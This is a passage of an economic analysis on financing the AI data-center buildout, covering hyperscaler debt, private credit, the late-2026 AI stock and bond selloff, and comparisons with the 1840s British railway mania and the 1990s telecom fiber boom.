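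### Events that have moved the budget by one percent of GDP

Apart from wars, the largest sudden increases in recent federal spending were responses to a financial crisis and a pandemic. The table gives the total each law provided, although agencies spent some of it over several years. The last row is the closest precedent for a program based on technological rivalry with China.

| Event | Law | Sum | Share of that year's GDP |
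|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Bank rescue, October 2008 | $700 billion | 4.7% |
| Recession | Recovery Act, February 2009 | $787 billion | 5.4% |
| Pandemic | CARES Act, March 2020 | $2.2 trillion | 10% |
| Pandemic | American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | $1.9 trillion | 8% |
| Dependence on Asian chip factories | CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | $53 billion | 0.2% |

The crisis laws passed quickly because voters and firms were already losing money. In 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, stocks fell sharply the same day, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. Most of the money in the first four laws replaced lost incomes, supported banks or helped state governments, and little of it paid for new technology. The CHIPS Act, which addressed a future danger, took two years to pass and provided about 0.04 percent of GDP a year for five years.

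Even a frightening achievement by a rival seems to raise government spending slowly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but NASA's budget didn't peak until 1966.

Several AI emergencies could plausibly raise federal spending by more than one percent of GDP, but in most cases the money wouldn't go to larger training runs. If AI put millions of people out of work within a year or two, Congress would probably send them money, as it did in the pandemic. If an AI boom ended in a banking crisis, it might rescue lenders. After a disaster caused by an AI system, Congress would be more likely to restrict developers than to fund them. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks such a crisis could build enough support for regulation to overcome the president's opposition, AsiaOne reports.

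The most plausible trigger for spending on AI development itself is a military event, such as a war or a Chinese system visibly defeating American defenses. Congress would then have a clear threat and a reason to think that more computing would counter it. Without such an event, I think the Congress elected in 2026 is very unlikely to appropriate one percent of GDP a year for AI. Loan guarantees would be easier to pass, but they work only if private lenders are willing to lend.

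## What capital markets can and will finance

Private lenders already put more than one percent of GDP a year into AI. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis from December 2026, reports that borrowers had sold more than $500 billion of AI-related debt since January, or about 1.6 percent of US GDP. The hyperscalers sold $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. By December, lenders were demanding much higher interest from some of these borrowers than they had in the summer.

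### How firms pay for a data center

Firms pay for investment first out of operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in after running costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, compares the hyperscalers' cash flow with their capital expenditure. The table uses the paper's figures as reported in a Financial Times column in The Irish Times. The operating cash flow in the first row is calculated from the other numbers.

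| Five hyperscalers, $ billions | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 252 | 603 | 708 |
| Capital expenditure | 97 | 416 | 801 |
| Capital expenditure as a share of cash flow | 38% | 69% | 113% |
| Cash left over | 155 | 187 | −93 |

In 2026, for the first time, the five firms together plan to invest more than their combined cash flow. Alphabet and Microsoft still expect to spend a little less than their own cash flow, Meta about as much, Amazon 36 percent more and Oracle 138 percent more. By the end of October, the five had raised their plans to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

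A firm that runs short of cash can sell ordinary bonds, which it must repay from its overall earnings even if the data center they fund fails. Amazon can borrow cheaply this way because lenders can count on income from its shops and cloud business. But too many bonds would hurt its credit rating, so hyperscalers also arrange for other entities to do the borrowing.

In a lease, a developer builds and owns the data center, borrows against the future rent, and rents the building to a hyperscaler for many years. The hyperscaler avoids the upfront cost, and the developer's lenders rely on the hyperscaler's promise to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh points out in a March draft that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported such large loans themselves. They rent computing from hyperscalers instead, and so in effect use the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

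In a joint venture, the hyperscaler and outside investors jointly own the data center, often through a special-purpose company that owns nothing else. Lenders to that company have a claim on the project, but generally not on the rest of the hyperscaler's business. Meta used this structure for Hyperion, a data center of about two gigawatts that cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of the project, and a special-purpose company funded by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl issued the bonds. The cost of about $15 billion per gigawatt is close to the usual cost of buildings and power alone, so Meta presumably pays for the chips separately.

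Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning funds that lend directly to firms and keep the loans until they are repaid. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) explain in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that such funds can fit a loan's terms to the risks of construction, which ordinary bonds and bank loans often can't. The funds' lending to AI-related firms has grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues expect this lending to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

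These arrangements can put a lot of debt on a single building. Morgan Stanley projected that hyperscalers' computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that debt would pay for about 40 percent of that. But according to Van Nieuwerburgh, much of the hyperscalers' own money goes into chips, while outside debt goes mostly into buildings and power, where it probably covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost. If debt pays for 75 percent of a building and the building loses more than a quarter of its value, the lenders can no longer recover everything by selling it.

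The hyperscalers' accounts don't show all of their obligations. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the ratings agency Moody's estimates the five firms had $770 billion of debt in mid-2026 and another $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which the debt figure leaves out. About $1 trillion of those commitments were leases on data centers that had not yet opened.

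### What the buildout would cost and have to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. The building costs $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and the chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. He estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, compared with about 57 gigawatts installed now. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. Work on another 118 gigawatts, which developers would finish after 2032, brings total investment from 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. By his comparison, that is a larger share than any earlier American infrastructure boom took.

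The March draft assumed 200 gigawatts and estimated a total of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh published a revision in October as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The 3.2 percent that Emirates 24/7 reported, or about $9 trillion, evidently comes from this revision.

All three versions depend on projects that developers have planned but may never finish. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could threaten around 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028. If developers lost 30 percent of the whole program, the September figure would fall to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues, using older demand scenarios, expected data centers to take only 0.8 to 1.3 percent of GDP in about five years.

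CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports that under the September estimate the industry needs about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $100 billion a year at the time, so revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent a year. The revised figure, for a 10 percent return, is $3.55 trillion a year.

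A rough calculation gives the part of this that only repays the investment. Spreading a cost *C* over *n* equal yearly payments at a return *r*, as a mortgage does, makes each payment

*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Each gigawatt costs about $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. If the buildings last 20 years, the 183 gigawatts have to earn the following amounts every year.

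| Return that investors require | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 10% | $1.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 15% | $1.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and research, which presumably explains part of the gap to $3.55 trillion. In the table, the life of the chips matters more than the required return. Replacing chips after three years instead of five adds about $700 billion a year, while raising the required return from 10 to 15 percent adds less than $300 billion.

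Other estimates of the revenue gap come from people who sell financial or technical advice, and they vary widely. *The economics of AI scale*, by the large bond manager PIMCO, describes a scenario in which 4.9 billion monthly users each bring in $20 a month, or about $1.2 trillion a year in total. That would take more than half the world's population unless many of the users are software agents. According to 赵's *不只是Coreweave，数据中心债券正遭到“集体抛售”*, the consultancy Gartner calculates that data-center operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total by the end of 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion.

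Revenue of $3.7 trillion would be about 9 percent of GDP in 2032 if the economy grew by 5 percent a year, not adjusted for inflation. That is close to the 8 percent share of output that Wachter and Wachter calculate for the AI sector if its productivity does not jump again, so on this estimate too the buildout could pay off without transformative AI.

### How much money there is

The world probably saves enough to finance $10.3 trillion of AI spending over eight years. It saves roughly a quarter of its output, or more than $25 trillion a year, and the spending would take about 5 percent of that. The strain on the United States would be greater. Private investment in buildings, equipment, software and research is a little over a sixth of US GDP, so AI spending at 3.63 percent of GDP would take about a fifth of it. Unless Americans saved more or foreigners lent more, other firms and home buyers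 would have to invest less.

Savers also have to be willing to take the risk. Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force* cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that AI accounted for about half of all investment-grade bonds sold in 2026 up to May, more than a third of high-yield bonds, and 87 percent of venture capital. (Ratings agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default and high-yield borrowers riskier.) A fund that holds that much of one industry's debt usually wants more interest before it buys another bond. Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply about $800 billion for data centers by 2028, more than a third of the $2.2 trillion that private credit funds now manage. That estimate looks hard to reconcile with the BIS forecast of at most $600 billion by 2030.

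The extra interest a risky borrower pays over a safe government bond is called the spread. A lender who wants to break even on average needs a spread of about

yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

A lender who sees a 5 percent yearly chance of default, and expects to lose 60 cents on the dollar if it happens, needs a spread of about 3 percentage points to cover expected losses. In practice lenders ask for more because they dislike the risk. They don't share in the profits if AI succeeds, so the prospect of a $100 trillion payoff does little to make debt cheaper.

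In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues pointed out that private-credit funds charged AI firms a spread of 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers, while share prices implied enormous future profits. They argued that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

AI borrowing also raises costs for other borrowers, though the evidence suggests that most of the effect has stayed within the industry. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that the spread on hyperscalers' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points in 2026 through October, against 0.04 points for investment-grade bonds in general. But Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said that large sales of technology bonds were one reason yields on government debt had risen. If so, every borrower pays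 a little more, including home buyers and the Treasury.

### Why the hyperscalers can carry more debt than past borrowers

The hyperscalers' debt of $770 billion is only about 13 months of their operating cash flow. Moody's thinks most of them can absorb more, though it warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow the ones with less room. If their cash flow grows 17 percent in 2027, as it is expected to in 2026, it will reach about $830 billion. If capital expenditure reaches the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimate, the five firms would have to find about $260 billion elsewhere, plus the money for their dividends. Borrowing the $260 billion would add a third to their debt in one year. They could borrow at that rate for a few years but not for a decade, unless AI revenue arrives.

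In *AI briefing*, a paper from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Bivens finds the AI boom less worrying than the housing bubble that ended in 2008. He hasn't seen financing as fragile as the mortgage market's was. He also estimates that a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumer spending by only about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP, because people spend about two cents less for each dollar their shares lose in value. A fall in house prices cuts spending by at least twice as much per dollar. Aldasoro and colleagues also call the risks to the financial system moderate, but add that the boom depends on AI firms meeting high expectations and that some of the debt is hidden.

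Van Nieuwerburgh is more worried, because he thinks outside financing changes who bears the risk without removing it. He told reporters that the opacity of the special-purpose companies was "somewhat reminiscent" of subprime mortgages. The two views are compatible if they describe different borrowers. Alphabet's bonds are among the safest corporate debt, while repayment of a bond that finances a half-built data center depends on the builder, the power supply and one or two tenants.

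### Chips and tenants as security

Chips make poor collateral because they lose value quickly. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a chip's resale value should fall by about 26 percent a year. Suppose a lender pays for 90 percent of $100 of chips and the borrower repays the principal in equal yearly installments over five years. After one year the borrower owes $72 and the chips are worth $74, and after two years it owes $54 and the chips are worth $55. The chips barely cover the loan even if nothing goes wrong. If a better chip or a fall in demand cut the resale value by 40 percent in the first year, the chips would be worth $12 less than the debt.

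Lenders still accept AI chips as collateral. CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a firm that specializes in renting out AI computing. At the beginning of December its ordinary bonds yielded around 17.5 percent, but it expected to pay only 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, which would be secured by Nvidia chips and cover more than 90 percent of the purchase. The gap of about ten points shows how much lenders who doubt the company value a claim on specific chips, and presumably on the customer contracts that go with them.

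Those contracts come from a few customers. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German report on a Wall Street Journal story, puts OpenAI's computing contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others at around $750 billion. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build what OpenAI ordered. In late November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20 percent below its target for the quarter. After the story appeared, Oracle's shares fell almost 5 percent in overnight trading and CoreWeave's fell 7 percent.

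Suppliers and customers also own parts of each other. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and received $10 billion from it in the September quarter, or 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would lose income and the value of its stake at the same time. Lenders who had spread their money over several AI firms to limit their risk would then see the same event hurt all of those firms.

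### The selloff of late 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index reached a record on October 6, 2026, but prices for data-center debt fell soon afterward. According to 赵, who relays the Financial Times, OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing and disclosed less revenue than investors expected, and Anthropic's growth had slowed. By mid-October CoreWeave's bonds traded below 80 cents on the dollar, a level at which investors usually consider a borrower distressed. The bonds for Hyperion had fallen from above face value in July to about 92 cents, and those for a Georgia data center that Microsoft leases to under 88, even though both projects had strong tenants.

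The larger fall in shares came after the November 3 elections, in which voters backed limits on data centers. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On November 5, Nvidia's shares dropped 9 percent and CoreWeave's 12 percent. Two weeks later, the Nasdaq fell 10 percent in its worst week since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value (Croucher, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, 2026). On November 25, the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20 percent below its October record (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

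Doubts about AI spending were only one cause of the slide in AI stocks. Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a personal scandal in November and returned within weeks, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, and the Trump administration proposed new tariffs. But shares in the server maker Dell fell even though it raised its forecasts for the third time that year. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* attributes the fall to worry about the cost of building AI.

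Spreads are a better measure than share prices of how much harder borrowing became. The table gives the median increase in spreads over the three months to December 2, from the Reuters analysis in CNA. The last column converts that into the added yearly chance of default, assuming lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar if a borrower defaults and ask nothing extra for bearing risk. Lenders do ask for more, so the true increases in default risk are probably smaller.

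| Borrower | Rise in spread (percentage points) | Added yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Black Pearl, a data-center company with Amazon as tenant | 0.61 | 1.0% |
| Data-center projects in general | 1.18 | 2.0% |
| Oracle | 1.78 | 3.0% |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, with CoreWeave as tenant | 2.90 | 4.8% |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 | 9.3% |

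So funding tightened within weeks for the weakest borrowers and hardly at all for the strongest. For the four large firms, an extra 0.15 points on $100 billion of new bonds costs $150 million a year, a negligible amount for them. A developer who borrows 75 percent of the $13 billion cost of buildings and power for one gigawatt would pay about $115 million more a year. That is about 1 percent of what the whole gigawatt has to earn, but over 7 percent of what the buildings and power have to earn, the part that provides the developer's profit. The Information reported one banker's example of a project that returns 12 percent when borrowing costs almost as much, which leaves the owner almost nothing for the risk.

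Some financing had already become harder to get at any price. 董 reports that in October, three banks that had helped finance OpenAI's and Oracle's data centers (Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG) were choosing projects more carefully, partly because Oracle had tried to use a power delay in New Mexico to excuse itself from contract terms. No major deal had failed by then. In November, CoreWeave said it planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027.

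Anthropic raised $91 billion in its stock-market listing on November 19, even though the Nasdaq was having its worst week in six years (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026). Six days later its shares traded 11 percent below the listing price. That will make it harder for the next developer, most likely OpenAI, to sell shares.

Spending responds more slowly than prices because firms order capacity a year or more ahead. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reported in mid-November that analysts were trimming their forecasts of the buildout while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years ahead. Moody's still expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If the weaker builders can't borrow, the hyperscalers will have to put more of that spending on their own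 balance sheets or open fewer data centers than they have leased.

### Paying for one training run at the ceiling

A developer could not borrow $315 billion, or one percent of GDP, against a training run, because a failed run leaves lenders nothing to seize. It would have to use its own cash or raise money from shareholders, even though lenders supplied more than $315 billion to the sector in eleven months.

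Amazon's plans imply operating cash flow of roughly $160 billion in 2026, so a training run at Cotra's ceiling would take about two years of that cash flow. Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, but it raised less than a third of the cost of such a run. The five hyperscalers could jointly pay for one with about 44 percent of their combined cash flow, but they are rivals, and each would have to cancel data centers that its customers are waiting for.

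## Railway mania and the telecom fiber boom

Private investors have paid for buildouts as large as the AI one before, relative to the size of the economy. In the 1840s, British savers invested an average of 4.6 percent of GDP a year in railways for six years, with almost no government money, and most earned little. Investors in American railroads in the 1870s and in telecom networks in the late 1990s also lost heavily on equipment that other people kept using.

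### Paying for a railway in installments

British railway companies were private but needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell them land. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), Parliament approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The country had about 2,000 miles in service when the rush began.

Investors could back so many lines at once because they paid for their shares in installments. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, finds that they put down less than 10 percent of the price on average and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Suppose a share cost £20, with £1 due upfront. If investors expected the fully paid share to be worth £22, the £1 stake was worth £3. If they expected it to be worth only £15, the holder still owed £19 and stood to lose £5, five times the deposit.

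In 1845, people who received new shares and sold them on the first day of trading roughly doubled their money on average. When the market peaked that August, the London Stock Exchange listed almost 200 new railways, and their shareholders had paid in enough to build fewer than 20 of them.

These calls for money were more binding than the later rounds in revenue-gated investment, because a company could sue shareholders who didn't pay and could also take back their shares and sell them. Campbell finds that shareholders defaulted more often when a share was worth less than the payment due, so some treated the debt as an option. The companies still collected enough to build thousands of miles of track.

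### Seven percent of GDP in one year

The table uses Odlyzko's figures, with the shares of GDP calculated from them.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £7.5 million | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
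| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £11.4 million | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £12.7 million | £1,918 |

*Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates by the historian Brian Mitchell that put the 1847 peak in railway investment at 6.7 percent of GDP. Nobody measured GDP at the time, so a gap of this size between estimates is unsurprising. The same share of US GDP in 2026 would be $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion, about three times what the five hyperscalers plan to spend.

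Railways took half of all British investment in 1847. Investment in everything else also rose, from about £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, so railways didn't simply take money from other uses. Even so, a parliamentary committee listed railway spending among the causes of that year's commercial crisis.

Railway spending kept rising long after share prices began to fall. Prices fell 18 percent in the three months after August 1845 and were 66 percent below their peak by April 1850, yet investment peaked in 1847. Construction started a year or more after Parliament approved a line, and shareholders had already promised the money. Finishing a half-built line for a small return was also better than abandoning it for none. Anthropic's non-cancelable computing contracts could have the same effect, so the fall in AI shares in late 2026 is weak evidence about spending in 2027.

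Heavy investment also continued after the mania. Parliament approved only 8 miles of new line in 1850, but by Odlyzko's figures investors still put between 1.2 and 1.9 percent of GDP into railways every year from 1851 to 1860.

### What British investors earned

Campbell and Turner track dividends as a percentage of the money shareholders had paid in. These dividends rose from 4.7 percent in 1843 to 7.0 percent in 1847, fell to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850, and never came near their earlier height in the next two decades. British government bonds yielded about 3 percent with far less risk. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that cost £50 at issue and had once traded at £120. In late 1849 they were worth £20.

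The new lines earned much less than the old ones. In 1850 the part of Brontë's railway that existed before the mania returned 10.1 percent to shareholders, while the part built during it lost 0.3 percent. The new lines mostly served thinly populated districts or competed with existing routes. The share of track sections with no alternative route by rail fell from two-thirds in 1843 to 29 percent in 1850. Campbell and Turner think managers built such lines largely because a rival would otherwise have built them, much as in the contest that *The AI investment race* describes.

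Passengers did much better than shareholders. During the 1840s the number of passengers rose by 180 percent while their total spending on fares rose by 109 percent, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Shorter journeys may explain part of the drop, but fares fell in every class. Railways also gave Britain what Odlyzko considers the best transport network in the world. In 1855 the *Economist* called them an honor to the country, but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures."

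Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko thinks they ignored trustworthy evidence that there would never be enough traffic. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that they forecast dividends well for the next few years but badly after that, and that they valued railway shares much like other shares after accounting for short-term growth. Either way, the spending of 7 percent of GDP is poor evidence that the railways were worth that much to the people who paid for them.

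### The mania that paid off

*Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes two earlier British manias with very different results. In the 1820s, investors put £43 million, slightly over 10 percent of a year's GDP, into foreign loans and ventures such as Latin American mines, and lost nearly all of it. In the 1830s, they put about £70 million into railways. Share prices collapsed early on, but by 1844 investors who had kept their shares had earned more than government bonds would have paid.

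*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents the 1830s as a counterexample to the rule that wild speculation always ends in losses. Odlyzko also thinks this success misled the investors of the 1840s, who had seen skeptics proved wrong a few years before. An early crash or success is therefore weak evidence of whether a technology will repay its investors, including those who invest in later rounds.

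The closest private precedent for Cotra's ceiling, the London and Birmingham Railway, also dates from the 1830s. It cost about £5 million, or 1 percent of a year's GDP, and private investors paid for all of it over five years. Cotra measured the Manhattan Project and Apollo the same way, by comparing total cost with a single year's GDP. The same share of 2026 US GDP would be $315 billion.

But its investors took less risk than the buyers of a training run would. They knew from the Liverpool and Manchester line, which opened in 1830, that a railway between large cities worked. If traffic had been low, they would still have owned 112 miles of track, whereas a failed training run leaves little to sell.

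### American railroads

Estimates of average US railroad investment are fairly close. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gave 2.4 percent of GDP for 1865 to 1890, and the Irish Times column reports his September estimate as 2.2 percent for 1870 to 1890. Justin Fox's Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), also gives 2.4 percent for the 1870s and 1880s, based on data from the economist Melville Ulmer. Investment varied widely, from nearly 6 percent near the start of the period to 0.3 percent in the depression after the financial crisis of 1893.

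American railroads borrowed heavily to build. According to EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions, the railroads eventually offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy. Many railroads went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, which set off the panic of 1873. Investors still paid for another building boom in the 1880s.

American railroads are weaker evidence than British ones of what investors will do without government support, because governments everywhere except Britain were heavily involved in financing railroads, as Odlyzko notes.

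### How large the telecom boom was

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and new competitors laid fiber-optic cable across the United States to carry internet traffic. Estimates of the boom's size as a share of GDP depend on which spending is included.

| What is counted | Period | Spending per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber networks alone | four years to about 2001 | over $22 billion | 0.2% |
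| Capital expenditure of 116 telecom companies | 1996–2001 | $74 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital expenditure of telecom service companies | 2000 (peak) | $121 billion | 1.2% |
| All computers, communications equipment and software | late 2000 (peak) | – | 4.6% |

The first row comes from InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, which put the fiber laid in four years at more than $90 billion. The second comes from a Los Angeles Times (2002) analysis of company accounts, which found over $444 billion of spending in six years. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft also gives 0.8 percent, as an average for 1996 to 2003. Estimates are lower when they average over the whole boom instead of using the peak year, and higher when they add equipment bought by firms outside the industry to the carriers' own spending.

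The last row shows why the AI buildout can look larger or smaller than the 1990s boom. Five firms' planned spending in 2026 is about twice what telecom carriers spent at their peak, but only about half of what all American businesses spent on information technology in 2000. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that firms that used the technology drove the earlier boom, whereas firms that produce it are driving this one.

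### The forecasts and the unused fiber

Industry officials said internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, according to the Richmond Fed, while it actually grew about 100 percent a year. Carriers used the claim to justify their spending. Doubling every 90 days means growing about sixteenfold a year, so traffic would grow about 65,000-fold in four years at the claimed rate, compared with about 16-fold at the actual rate.

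The carriers installed far less fiber than that. In a talk on the crash, Odlyzko estimated that long-distance fiber grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, which was less than the growth in traffic. There was still a glut because better equipment could send many more wavelengths of light through each strand.

InternetNews cites a Merrill Lynch estimate that customers were using only 2.6 percent of the new fiber, and Deseret News gave 5 percent in 2001. These figures overstate the waste. Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, explains that carriers deliberately leave plenty of room for growth because the fiber itself is a small part of the expense. It offers a better measure, traffic as a share of the capacity of a fully equipped network, which was 5 to 15 percent.

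Carriers had also built too much long-distance capacity, while homes and offices lacked fast connections to it. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that a few hundred feet of fiber from the street to a building could cost $200,000, more than carriers or their customers could pay.

### Who paid for the fiber and who benefited

InternetNews put the industry's debt at $650 billion and reported that $14 billion of its bonds had already defaulted that year. The bust caused 60 bankruptcies, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. By mid-2002 it had eliminated more than 400,000 jobs and trillions of dollars in shareholder wealth, the Los Angeles Times found. Spending on telecom equipment, which had grown 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, fell 24 percent in 2001. Odlyzko adds that the crash hurt suppliers much more than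 phone companies, whose total revenue kept rising.

Companies that bought networks from bankrupt owners could profit at prices for capacity that had ruined the builders. If a network cost $1 billion to build and earns $30 million a year after expenses, its builder gets an annual return of 3 percent, while someone who buys it for $100 million gets 30 percent. Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $12 billion, sold 61.5 percent of itself to a Singaporean company for $250 million. Internet companies and their users also got cheap capacity without having paid for the cables.

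The gains arrived slowly. According to Communications of the ACM, companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of a decade, then installed 19 million miles of it in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the old fiber was still unused. In an online discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a network engineer had the impression that carriers never put much of it into use because better fiber became available.

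### What the booms imply for AI spending

The British mania shows that private investors can put several percent of GDP a year into one technology for years. British railways took 4.6 percent of GDP from 1845 to 1850, more than the 3.6 percent projected for the AI buildout. The column in The Irish Times calls the AI buildout the biggest investment boom of all in a single sector, which is true only of the United States. Aldasoro and colleagues find that Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s each grew by more than 5 percent of GDP, though neither was a new technology. These booms give no reason to expect sector-wide spending to stop at one percent.

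Investors can also spend this much on something that never repays them. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), compares AI spending with the railroad boom that crashed in 1873 and warns that spending on this scale has ended badly before. Aldasoro and colleagues find that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when past booms ended, and most sharply after the dot-com boom. They find little evidence that growth was higher in the following five years, even when a new technology had driven the boom. Their measure would miss benefits that arrive later, as many of the benefits of railways and fiber did.

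### How long the assets last

Railways and fiber cables last long enough to be useful even if demand takes decades to arrive, but AI chips don't. Fox notes that Americans still use fiber from the late 1990s and some railroad infrastructure from 1873, and he doubts that Nvidia's 2025 chips will be of much use even a decade later. Estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three to six years.

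If demand arrives ten years later than investors expected, a railway that lasts forty years still has three-quarters of its life left. Of every $100 spent on an AI data center, about $68 goes to computing equipment, which would be worthless after ten years. The other $32 pays for buildings and power, and if those last twenty years, about $16 of value remains. British railways took until 1856 to earn as much per mile as they had in 1845, and over those eleven years, owners of five-year chips would have had to replace them twice.

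Chips' short lives make a glut shorter, though, because firms can shed the excess within a few years by not replacing old chips. The public also gains less from a bust, because it doesn't inherit a cheap network that works for decades. Models and methods may outlast the chips, but they help the firms that paid for them only until rivals can copy them.

Because chips need frequent replacement, heavy spending on AI would also last longer if the technology succeeds. Railway companies could build a network once and then mostly maintain it, but AI firms have to replace most of their equipment every few years. An AI sector that spent 3 percent of GDP a year to reach a given size might have to spend almost as much to stay there.

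### Who finances the boom, and how fast revenue grows

Much of the AI investment comes from firms with large profits elsewhere, whereas railway shareholders paid from their savings and telecom companies relied heavily on debt. Amazon could write off a year's chip purchases and survive, which most telecom companies of 2001 could not have done. The comparison is less favorable for weaker firms such as Oracle. Fox calculates that Oracle's capital expenditure in the year to mid-2025 was 46.5 percent of its revenue, a higher share than WorldCom, the telecom company whose collapse came to symbolize the bust, ever reached in the 1990s.

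AI revenue is also growing much faster than railway revenue did. From 1845 to 1850 British railways almost tripled their capital but only doubled their revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose about eightfold from 2024 to October 2026. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, while telecom carriers could not fill the fiber they had.

Better technology could still produce a glut of chips, as it did of fiber. Better algorithms let installed chips do more work. If demand for AI work grew more slowly than the algorithms improved, existing chips could meet it and new ones would stand idle.

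AI revenue must grow about 80 percent a year to repay the projected buildout. Internet traffic grew faster than that in the 1990s, and many of the companies that carried it still went bankrupt.
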